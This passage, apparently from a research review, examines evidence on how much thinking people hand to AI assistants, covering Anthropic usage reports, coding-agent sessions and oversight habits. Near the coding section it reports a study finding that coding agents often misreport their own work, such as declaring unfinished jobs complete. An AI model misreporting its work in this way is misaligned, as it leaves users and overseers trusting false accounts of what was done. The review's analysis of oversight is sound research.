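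By contrast, a study of colonoscopies found that after several clinics introduced an AI system that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were trained specialists doing a familiar task. But the researchers compared periods before and after the system arrived, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes that other things may have changed in between. Yao mentions a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant were still faster during its outages than they had been before they got it.

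The difference may come partly from what the tool leaves people to do. A lawyer who edits an AI's draft sees another way of wording a claim and has to decide whether it is better. A doctor who waits for a system to mark a growth on the screen may look less carefully. Nobody has tested this explanation across the two professions.

Long experience does not protect people when the task is new. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary describes the sample as mostly junior. At every level of experience, programmers who had the assistant scored lower on average than those who did not. Even the experienced programmers were beginners with Trio, and a senior employee who moves to an unfamiliar system, market or area of law may be in a similar position.

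## Claude conversations from 2025 to 2026

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the tasks and watched people for less than an hour. Companies that run AI assistants have records of millions of conversations in which people worked on their own problems. Since early 2025, Anthropic has analysed such records in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for and how they work with it. Anthropic is studying its own product and uses Claude to sort the conversations, which affects how much one can trust some of the results.

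### Five types of conversation

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) sorted a million conversations from one week in December 2024 into five types. They classed two as automated use and three as augmentative use, and Anthropic has kept this scheme since. The sample exchanges below paraphrase the paper's illustrations.

| Type | Class | What the person does | Sample exchange |
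|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automated | Hands over a whole task with little further interaction | Asks Claude to format a technical document and takes the result |
| Feedback loop | Automated | Mainly reports back what happened when they tried Claude's answer | Pastes in a script that fails, tries the repair, then pastes in the next error |
| Task iteration | Augmentative | Refines Claude's work over several rounds | Asks for a marketing strategy, likes the start and asks for concrete measures of success |
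| Learning | Augmentative | Looks for an explanation | Asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentative | Has Claude check the person's own work | Shows Claude a database query they have written and asks whether the logic is right |

Claude reads each conversation and chooses the type that appears most often in it, or answers that none fits. Its instructions are to focus on how the person structures requests. To protect users' privacy, the researchers see only grouped results. In this first count, 57% of the conversations were augmentative and 43% were automated.

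To check the labels, Handa and colleagues read 150 conversations and judged that Claude had picked the best type for 90.7% of them. Those conversations came from people who had sent Anthropic feedback on an answer and who may not be typical users. The check also tested only whether Claude had applied the definitions well, not whether the definitions separate people who are thinking from people who aren't.

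### What the form of an exchange can miss

A request for a translation is a directive, so it counts as automated. But in a June 2026 report, Anthropic rated how much freedom people left Claude to make decisions, and translations were among the lowest because the original text largely determines the answer. Apps, games and presentations were among the highest. As with the expert's and the novice's memos on printer prices, the form of an exchange may not show how much the person left the assistant to decide.

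Validation counts as augmentative even when the user delegates the judgment to Claude. A person who writes a database query and asks Claude whether it is correct has done the reasoning herself, but if she accepts the answer without thinking about it, she has delegated the step that matters most for catching mistakes. Learning has a similar problem, because a manager who asks Claude to explain a contract may want to understand it or may want to avoid reading it.

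The border between the two classes is also hard to draw. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop in June 2026 is a user who asks for an edit to an email and then wants it more casual. In the 2025 paper, a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then wants concrete measures is doing task iteration. Both users ask for a revision, but the first conversation counts as automated and the second as augmentative. Berry's repeated pasting of error messages fits the original definition of a feedback loop much better than the email example does.

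Claude also cannot see what happens outside the conversation. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that people may check an answer against other sources, rewrite it or use it only for inspiration, and suggest that the true augmentative share may therefore be higher than their figure. It could also be lower, since a person can have a long discussion with Claude and then paste the last reply into a report without reading it.

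These mistakes would matter less for tracking change if they stayed constant, just as a scale that always reads two kilos too high can still show weight gain. But better models change the form of conversations. Suppose an analyst used to ask for a chart and then request two corrections, and a new model gets the chart right the first time. Her conversation changes from task iteration to directive, although she still decides what the chart should show and looks it over.

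### A rise in directives and a partial reversal

The largest change in the record came between December 2024 and August 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% over that period. Automated use exceeded augmentative use for the first time. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the rise had partly reversed by November 2025.

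| Sample | Directive | All automated | All augmentative |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

The automated and augmentative shares add up to less than 100%, presumably because some conversations didn't fit any of the types. That would also explain why the first paper's figures of 43% and 57% differ slightly from those in the table.

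Part of the rise came from a change of classifier. Appel and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, to sort the August conversations. When they sorted them again with the older Sonnet 3.7, the automated share was 45% instead of 49%. That reduced the increase since December from 8 points to 4, so the change of model may account for as much as half of the original increase. The rise in directive use was still significant when Sonnet 3.7 was the classifier.

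Appel and colleagues offer three explanations for the remainder. The first is that Claude had improved, so people needed to correct it less. In support of this, the share of conversations about creating new code more than doubled, from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about fixing code fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. The second is that people may have become more confident about handing over whole tasks as they gained experience, which would be a change within individual users. The third is that the users may have been different people.

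The 7-point fall in directives over three months is difficult to reconcile with a steadily growing habit of delegating, since most users had more experience than before. Anthropic suggests that new features, including file creation and memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged collaboration, but did not test this. It still sees an underlying trend towards automation because the November share was higher than a year earlier, but three samples, with a change of classifier in between, are weak evidence of a trend.

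By February 2026, the augmentative share had risen slightly again, from 52% in November to 53%, according to PPC Land. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the increase to small rises in validation and learning. However, a separate rating in the same report shows that people also gave Claude slightly more autonomy to make decisions over those three months.

The mix of conversations had changed too. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because a surge in sign-ups brought in more casual users, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of student holidays. A one-percentage-point change between such different samples is very weak evidence about whether any individual had changed.

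### How the average can rise when nobody changes

Appel and colleagues checked for one kind of composition effect, in which directives become more common only because people bring Claude more of the tasks they usually hand over. They found that directives had become more common across a wide range of occupational tasks, and concluded that people had changed how they interact with Claude.

That check can't detect a change in who the users are. In an invented example, established users have 1,000 conversations in January, half about coding and half about writing. In August they have another 1,000, with the same split and the same habits. Newcomers also have 1,000 conversations in August, split the same way, but they give directives more often in both tasks.

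| Directive conversations | Coding | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established users, January | 150 of 500 (30%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) |
| Established users, August | 150 of 500 (30%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) |
| Newcomers, August | 270 of 500 (54%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) |
| Everyone, August | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 780 of 2,000 (39%) |

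The overall share rises from 27% to 39%, as it did in Anthropic's records. Directives become more common in both coding and writing, while the mix of tasks stays the same. A researcher who looked only at the totals for each task would conclude that people had started to delegate more, even though no user has changed.

To produce the whole increase, these newcomers would have to give directives almost twice as often as established users, which seems like a lot. If the classifier caused part of the increase and the real rise were only 6 points, a rate of 39% among newcomers would be enough. The average could also rise without newcomers if users who already delegate a lot started to use Claude more often than everyone else, because Anthropic counts conversations rather than people.

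Groups of users differ enough that a change in who uses Claude could move the totals. Among people who answered a survey for Anthropic's June 2026 report, women had an automated share 7.3 percentage points lower than men in similar occupations, and they made up only 12% of the sample. If women's share of use doubled to 24%, the automated share would fall by about 0.9 points (0.12 × 7.3) with no change in anyone's behaviour, which is about the size of the shift between November and February.

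The share of use that is automated also differs between countries. Appel and colleagues calculated what each country's share would be if its people handled every task the way users worldwide do, then compared this with the actual share. In countries with less use per head, the actual share was higher than expected from their tasks. If Claude spread faster in those countries than elsewhere, the worldwide share would rise for that reason alone.

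### Business traffic

Companies can also build Claude into their own software through a programming interface (API). Appel and colleagues sorted a million records of this traffic from August 2025 and found 77% automated and 12% augmentative. Software sends many of these requests, and the answers may go straight to a customer or into another program.

The high share is weak evidence of how employees think during the day. Suppose a company's programmers set up a system in which Claude answers customers' questions about bills. They decide once, when they design the system, what Claude should do. If it then answers 100,000 customers, the records contain 100,000 automated exchanges, although no employee delegated thinking 100,000 times. Someone who used to answer those customers may have lost that part of the job, which is what economists mean by automation.

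*Learning curves* reports that the automated share of this traffic had fallen sharply by February 2026. By then, much of the traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits a job into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately. Each record contains one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so Claude has to infer the type of interaction from a fragment. The fall therefore doesn't show that businesses had begun to collaborate more with Claude. PPC Land attributes it to a shift in how workflows are classified. In the same period, the shares of two highly automated uses, sales outreach and financial trading, at least doubled.

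### Long-standing users

Anthropic also compared people in the February sample by tenure. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to iterate on a task with Claude, and much less likely to give it directives. They were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and they used it for a wider range of tasks. Their requests took more years of education to understand.

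A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested the opposite, that experienced and sophisticated users would automate more. But the people who have used Claude longest give fewer directives. They would give the most if using Claude gradually led people to hand over more of their work and users were otherwise alike.

But Anthropic warns that early adopters may have differed from newcomers from the start, for instance because more of them were programmers. If so, they could have moved towards delegation and still be less directive than newcomers. Suppose they gave directives in 26% of their conversations when they joined and now do so in 31%, while newcomers start at 36%. The early adopters have moved 5 percentage points towards delegation, yet a comparison on a single day shows them delegating less than newcomers. A starting figure of 26% is plausible, since the average for all users was 27% in December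 2024.

The comparison also leaves out people who gave up on Claude, a problem known as survivorship bias. For example, 100 people might sign up, 50 who mostly give directives and 50 who mostly iterate. If 30 of those who give directives leave disappointed, but only 10 of those who iterate do, 20 and 40 remain. The share who iterate has risen from half to two-thirds without anyone learning to iterate.

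Long-standing users may also have moved their delegation out of chat. *Learning curves* describes coding work as migrating from chat to the more automated API traffic. A programmer who now hands whole tasks to Claude Code, and opens the chat only to talk through a difficult design, would rarely give directives in the chat records, even though she might be delegating far more than a year ago.

Anthropic's preferred explanation is that people learn by doing. Long-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 when it also accounted for the model, purpose and country. This makes it less likely that long-standing users succeeded only because they chose easier tasks. But Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, so the higher rate may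 partly reflect a style of conversation that Claude rates well. The figures on iteration and directives are unadjusted averages, so differences in the work people bring may explain some of that gap.

The tenure result is therefore evidence against the claim that people delegate more the longer they use an assistant. The claim can hold only if something else is hiding the drift, such as a large difference in how early adopters started out. Yao's records of competitive programmers are also evidence against it, since newer users accounted for most of the change in those records. Neither set of results rules out drift in some individuals. Anthropic expects to separate these explanations better as it collects records over a longer period.

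### The same task in chat and in Claude Code

By June 2026, many people were using Claude through products that work for a long time between instructions, so Anthropic could no longer rely on chat alone. It compared Claude Code with a combined sample from chat and Cowork, a newer product that can also carry out long tasks. Claude rated how much freedom it had to make decisions in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). This rating comes closer to measuring who made the decisions than the five types do.

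Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of that difference arose because people made different things in Claude Code. The rest, about a quarter of a point, arose because they handed over more of the work when making the same kinds of things.

The contrast is clearest for blog posts because people made similar requests in Claude Code and in chat or Cowork. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single prompt from a person.

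Anthropic concludes that the product is likely to affect Claude's autonomy more than the underlying model does. Anthropic's most capable models, the Opus series, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of the chat and Cowork conversations, which could have explained why Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code. But when Anthropic compared only conversations with its mid-range model, Sonnet, Claude still had 0.26 points more autonomy there.

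That conclusion is plausible, but people choose which product to use. Someone who wants to hand over a blog post may open Claude Code for that reason, in which case the product didn't cause the delegation. To separate the product's effect from the user's choice, researchers would need to assign people to a product or follow the same people as they moved between products.

The number of prompts also exaggerates the difference in thinking, since a single prompt can include a detailed outline and 13 rounds can involve very little thought, as they did for the printer firm's novice. The gap of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale is much smaller than the difference between 13 rounds and one, and it probably better reflects how much of the deciding people gave up. Studies of coding agents examine those decisions more closely by separating planning from execution.

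If the product does have a large effect, then in the yearly totals, people who switch from chat to Claude Code could look much like people who slowly formed a habit of delegating. These cases would require different responses. Someone worried about a slow habit might want reminders to think, while someone worried about the product might want it to stop and ask more often.

In conversations about the work of better-paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in conversations about the work of lower-paid ones, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic regards this as a sign of augmentation, because users did not contribute less when Claude contributed more. Turns are a crude measure of contribution, but the figures suggest that more work by Claude need not mean less by the user.

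### What heavier delegators report

None of these records shows what people gain or lose by delegating. In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying Claude users and linked each person's answers to a sample of up to 20 of their sessions from May and June. For each of the roughly 9,700 people in the analysis, Anthropic calculated the share of sessions, including those in Claude Code, that were directives or feedback loops.

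Overall, 68% said they were learning more with AI, and the share was about the same whether people delegated a lot or a little. People who delegated more were more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. They were also more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, and on how meaningful their work would be.

These answers go against the common worry that people who hand over whole tasks stop learning, and the sample is far larger than in any of the experiments. But the respondents were rating themselves, and their answers don't show what they were learning. A lawyer who delegates her drafting might learn a lot about managing an AI system while slowly getting worse at drafting. Anthropic accepts that the survey does not rule out a loss of skills. Measuring what people have learned requires a test without AI, like the quiz that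 Shen and Tamkin gave their programmers.

People may also delegate the tasks they have the least to learn from. The printer firm's expert could hand over every price memo, spend the time she saved on an unfamiliar market, and truthfully report that she was learning more. The novice might give the same answer because the finished memos look good, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the survey responses.

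People who delegated more also thought AI could do a larger share of their job without help. Anthropic notes that handing over entire tasks may show people what Claude can do, or that people who already believe it can do their work may be more willing to hand it over. If both are true, belief and delegation could reinforce each other over time, but a single survey can't show whether they do.

The respondents are not typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of employees in the United States, and another 23% were managers. Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions, so those who tried Claude and soon gave up are missing here too. The link between delegation and optimism hardly changed after accounting for how long people had used Claude. This makes early enthusiasts a less likely explanation for the link, but other kinds of selection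 could still explain it.

### Later studies and outside access

The June report is the latest in the series, and Anthropic last updated the Index's website on 26 June 2026. The company has since published related studies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This design avoids the composition effects in the chat records, but output data can't show whether the employee or the AI did the thinking. The study does identify a limit on verification, since even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

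Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. This is a reason to keep measuring the manner of use as well as the amount, even though the five types are a rough measure of manner.

Outside researchers have limited means of checking these findings. Anthropic publishes Index data only after Claude has sorted and grouped the conversations, so they can't reread the conversations and apply a different definition of delegation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges part of the problem, noting that analyses by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. It describes a trial in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude use and analysed the results independently,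 while Anthropic collected the data. A group with such access could ask Claude to record who proposed the goal, who set the requirements and who rejected a draft, then compare Claude's labels with the judgement of the people who had the conversations.

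## Coding agents and who makes the decisions

People leave more of the decisions to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, when they use it through Claude Code, a coding agent, than they do in chat. Claude Code can read and change files, run commands and use the results to choose its next step. OpenAI's Codex works in much the same way. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex done for OpenAI, found that people mostly ask Codex to produce something, such as working code, a document or a data analysis, and less often ask it for advice.

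### From instruction to review

Suppose the printer firm's expert wants her price comparison every month. She opens a coding agent in the folder with her rivals' price sheets and asks for a program that lists every model whose discounted price has changed by more than 5%. The agent reads the sheets, writes a script and runs it. The script fails because one rival has renamed a column, so the agent fixes the script, runs it again and reports that the job is done. She sees that some prices on the list include service contracts and types a second instruction to leave those out.

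Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical coding session has about four rounds of instruction and response. Each instruction leads the agent to take about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

The expert has written no code, and neither would a novice using the same agent, so we can't tell much about who did the thinking from who wrote the code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept, and in 25% it wrote none of it. Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of their prompts. Some of those replies may have taken little thought, like the error messages that Berry pasted into Gemini,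 but developers objected about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they wrote it themselves.

People can make decisions before, during and after the agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits in advance, such as files the agent must not delete. They drafted plans with the agent and broke large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work and mostly reviewed the result. How closely they reviewed it depended on the job. One approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

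### Counting decisions

Anthropic's study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It classified each as planning, such as choosing an approach, or execution, such as choosing which files to change, what programming language to use or which commands to run. It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

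On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in chatbot conversations, where people did most of the shaping and little of the executing.

The percentages give every decision equal weight. In the printer example, the expert decides to track discounted prices, to ignore changes below 5% and to leave out service contracts. Suppose the agent decides to skip models that a rival has stopped selling, without telling her. She has made three of the four planning decisions, or 75%. But the fourth could matter most, because a rival that withdraws its cheapest printer has in effect raised its prices, and her list wouldn't show this. A classifier might also reasonably label the agent's choice an execution decision, because skipping those models takes only a line of code.

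It is also unclear who makes the decision when the agent proposes something and the user agrees. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study of Claude Code, found that when Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). A user who replies "the second one" may have weighed both options or picked one at random. The printer firm's novice, who accepted every suggestion, could have appeared to be making decisions if the assistant had phrased its suggestions as questions.

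Some evidence suggests that people judge plans rather than approve them automatically. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Most single actions are routine, so the 3% rejection rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

### Expertise and longer chains of work

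The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong.

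In a typical novice session, each instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. Part of this gap reflects differences in the work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

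Even the smaller gap goes against the idea that people who hand over more work must understand it less. An expert's instruction can settle many questions in advance, so the agent can do more before it needs another. The accountant who lists her reconciliation rules has done the thinking that matters, even if she never looks at the code. Someone who cannot state the rules has to work in small steps and may contribute less to each.

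But Claude can also take long chains of actions when people have handed over the planning. When users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per instruction. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16, more than in the typical expert session. The number of actions is therefore no better than the number of messages for judging who did the thinking.

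RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises Suproteem Sarkar's study of people using Cursor, another coding tool. More experienced developers were slightly more likely to send the agent a planning message before any code was written. People who planned first also accepted more of what the agent produced, which may partly reflect better instructions and not just less scrutiny.

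Anthropic also compared how sessions ended. A session was a "verified success" if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and found at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if it showed clear evidence of a failure along the way, and was "abandoned" if it then failed without producing any code. The figures compare sessions that match on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject, and whether the user worked in software.

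| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

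Anthropic's measure of expertise probably exaggerates how much expertise affects verified success. Asking Claude to run tests raises a user's expertise rating, and the tests count as evidence of success if they pass. A novice whose program works equally well but who never tests it would score lower on both. A session that goes badly could also make the user look less expert, because Claude has more to correct. The testing problem cannot explain the whole difference, because novices still trailed by about 14 points on partial success, which doesn't require a test or a confirmation. The problem with bad sessions might affect both measures of success.

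### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action, but they could switch on full auto-approval instead. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people who had completed around 10 sessions. A turn is everything Claude does in response to one instruction.

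Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, but not necessarily less. A newcomer checks each step before it happens, so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets Claude run and steps in when it goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when that is likely. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which fits this explanation. But 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

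The same figures could also come from people paying less attention. Someone who is tired of approving harmless commands may turn off approval requests and then notice only the most obvious mistakes. Interruptions would still rise, because a user who no longer sees requests has to interrupt Claude to stop it. Suppose a new user sees three requests per turn and rejects 3% of them, the overall rate Anthropic later reported. She stops Claude at a request in about 9% of turns (1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.09). If she also interrupts it in another 5%, she steps in during about 14% of turns. A colleague who approves everything automatically and interrupts in 9% of turns steps in less often overall, although she interrupts almost twice as often.

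The most experienced users in this comparison are also unusual. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day for up to five months. They may have preferred auto-approval from the start, just as long-standing chat users may give fewer directives because they were early adopters. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step.

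Other research supports parts of both explanations. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months, while developers interrupted the agent at about the same rate. If they had been losing interest as they handed over more code, they would probably have interrupted less, although different developers may have joined during that time. But Anthropic reported in August 2026 that people reviewing an agent's requests noticed fewer problems as a session went on.

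Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found little sign that people who gave an agent more freedom compensated by taking more care elsewhere. These users tended to approve the agent's actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Even among users who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could be due to chance.

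Both explanations may be right about different decisions. When Wu and colleagues asked why people stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% that it was about to run a risky command. Together with the high rejection rate for plans, this suggests that many people keep checking the agent's overall direction but stop checking individual steps. That can be a sensible use of time when mistakes are easy to undo. It is riskier when an action can delete data or expose a password, because the finished code may not show that either has happened.

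People may also pay less attention to each agent because they have more of them to watch. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

Auto-approval is a poorer measure of trust than it was in February. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A new user who has never thought about approvals may therefore see very few requests. Researchers tracking changes in supervision will need to look at interruptions, rejected plans and corrections instead.

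### What Anthropic's engineers hand over

Transcripts can show what people delegated, but interviews are better for finding out why. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and compared 200,000 of the company's Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Some took that phrase to mean work that needed no checking, while others allowed for a light check.

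The engineers handed over tasks that were easy to verify, separate from the rest of a project, or dull, as well as work where code quality hardly mattered, such as a script they would use once. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on knowing the organisation or on what several called "taste". This division is close to Kuhn and colleagues' distinction between outsourcing and offloading, although the engineers reached it by trial and error.

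But many engineers described starting with simple questions and handing over harder work as they came to trust Claude. One compared this to using Google Maps first for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute. The comparison is less reassuring than the engineer may have intended, given the evidence that habitual users of satellite navigation have worse spatial memory.

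Between February and August, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of transcripts involving design or planning rose from 1% to 10%, so engineers were bringing Claude into work they said they kept for themselves. The increase in design and planning work doesn't show that Claude was making the decisions, because an engineer who asks for three designs and rejects two may still be doing the judging.

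People can intervene less without being less careful. In later figures from Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct.

Some engineers feared for their skills because they no longer learned as much by accident. Tracking down a difficult bug by hand means reading a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, which gradually teaches an engineer how the whole system works. Claude often goes straight to the bug, so the engineer skips that reading. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asked the AI how to use it, and could no longer answer colleagues' questions from memory.

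Others worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". To supervise Claude, engineers need the coding skills that they may lose by relying on it. One had seen Claude propose a clever solution whose danger only someone with experience would have recognised. A senior engineer felt fairly safe because years of coding by hand had taught them what a good answer looks like, but said a beginner would need to make a deliberate effort to learn this. Some engineers occasionally solved a problem without Claude to keep up their skills.

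Several disagreed that this was a problem. One accepted that their skills were declining but thought they could recover them if necessary. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third said that trying out ideas faster had helped them learn. Some compared the change to the arrival of programming languages that manage memory automatically, after which most engineers no longer needed to understand memory management in detail. That comparison works only if engineers can rely on an agent's code as they rely on those languages, without regularly inspecting it.

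These views come from employees of the company that makes Claude, and their answers were not anonymous. People with strong opinions were probably also more likely to respond. The study did not test anyone's skills.

### Planning becomes a shared task

Independent surveys from 2026 also suggest that developers keep more control over planning than over other work, but less than they used to. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how much freedom they gave an agent in each of 11 activities. Planning had the smallest share of high ratings, at 34%, and testing had the largest, at 53%. But the type of activity explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and differences between developers explained about 28%. Some developers let an agent plan independently and others supervised even its tests, so the average division of work describes few individuals well.

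Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, looked for change over time. They first studied what four prominent early adopters had written in 2025. All four kept humans in charge of the software's purpose and overall structure, and responsible for the result. In August and September 2026, the researchers asked developers who should do each of 19 tasks. Most of the 2025 pattern still held among the 171 respondents who used agents. But these respondents considered two tasks shared that the early adopters had kept for themselves, and the researchers link one of these changes to agents' improved planning.

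In the same survey, 68% of those who used agents agreed that they were willing to let AI tools do more of their work as they gained experience. This is direct evidence of drift, though it is self-reported. But people can hand over more work without handing over more judgement, and the tools improved while people were gaining that experience. Nearly all respondents still thought developers should answer for an agent's mistakes.

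In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Their choice of when to delegate therefore depended partly on what they wanted to learn. Records of agent sessions can't show this because they don't include work done without an agent.

### Whether the user understood the code

Everything in Anthropic's June study depends on how a model labeled transcripts. Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. It is much harder to check whether a person made a decision or was an expert. Anthropic says its labels agree with those of a stronger model in most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake about what an expert sounds like. Many sessions are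 also too long and complex for human readers to provide a dependable check.

The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use, so the 70% figure covers only sessions where someone was there to make decisions. Anthropic also couldn't see whether people used the code afterwards. In the open-source logs, developers saved only about 59% of the code that agents produced.

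These records don't show whether the user understood the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described their understanding of an agent's code as "very surface level" and had spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Several interviewees relied on the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.

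Relying on a coding agent's account of its own work can be a mistake. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions for moments when developers objected to an agent's work. They found 16,118 cases, and in about 23% of them the agent had misreported what it had done, for example by declaring an unfinished job complete. Misreports became a larger share of the problems over time, even though problems in general became less common. The count includes only misreports that developers noticed and mentioned, because when a developer believes a false report, the session record looks the same as if the report were true.

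How much a user needs to understand depends on what they have to judge. The printer firm's expert can test her program against last month's price sheets without reading any Python, and she would recognise an absurd result. She might still miss the discontinued models, because to find them she would need to know about a rule that she did not set and cannot see in the output. Researchers could test whether someone who made 70% of the planning decisions also knew about the other 30% by asking them, straight after a session, what their program does in a few unusual cases.

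## Workplaces and users followed over months

Following the same people avoids the composition effects that complicate Anthropic's samples of conversations, as long as most of them stay in the study. Researchers have done this in offices and through interviews and surveys, over periods from six months to two years. But to detect drift, they also need to know which steps of thinking people handed over, and most researchers recorded something easier to measure, such as hours spent on email.

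### Less email and the same meetings

The largest of these studies, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), is a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. It followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024, half of whom received a licence. Microsoft, which employs three of the four researchers, recorded everyone's activity in Outlook, Teams and Word for several months beforehand and about six months afterwards.

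| Hours per week | Average before the trial | Effect of having a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
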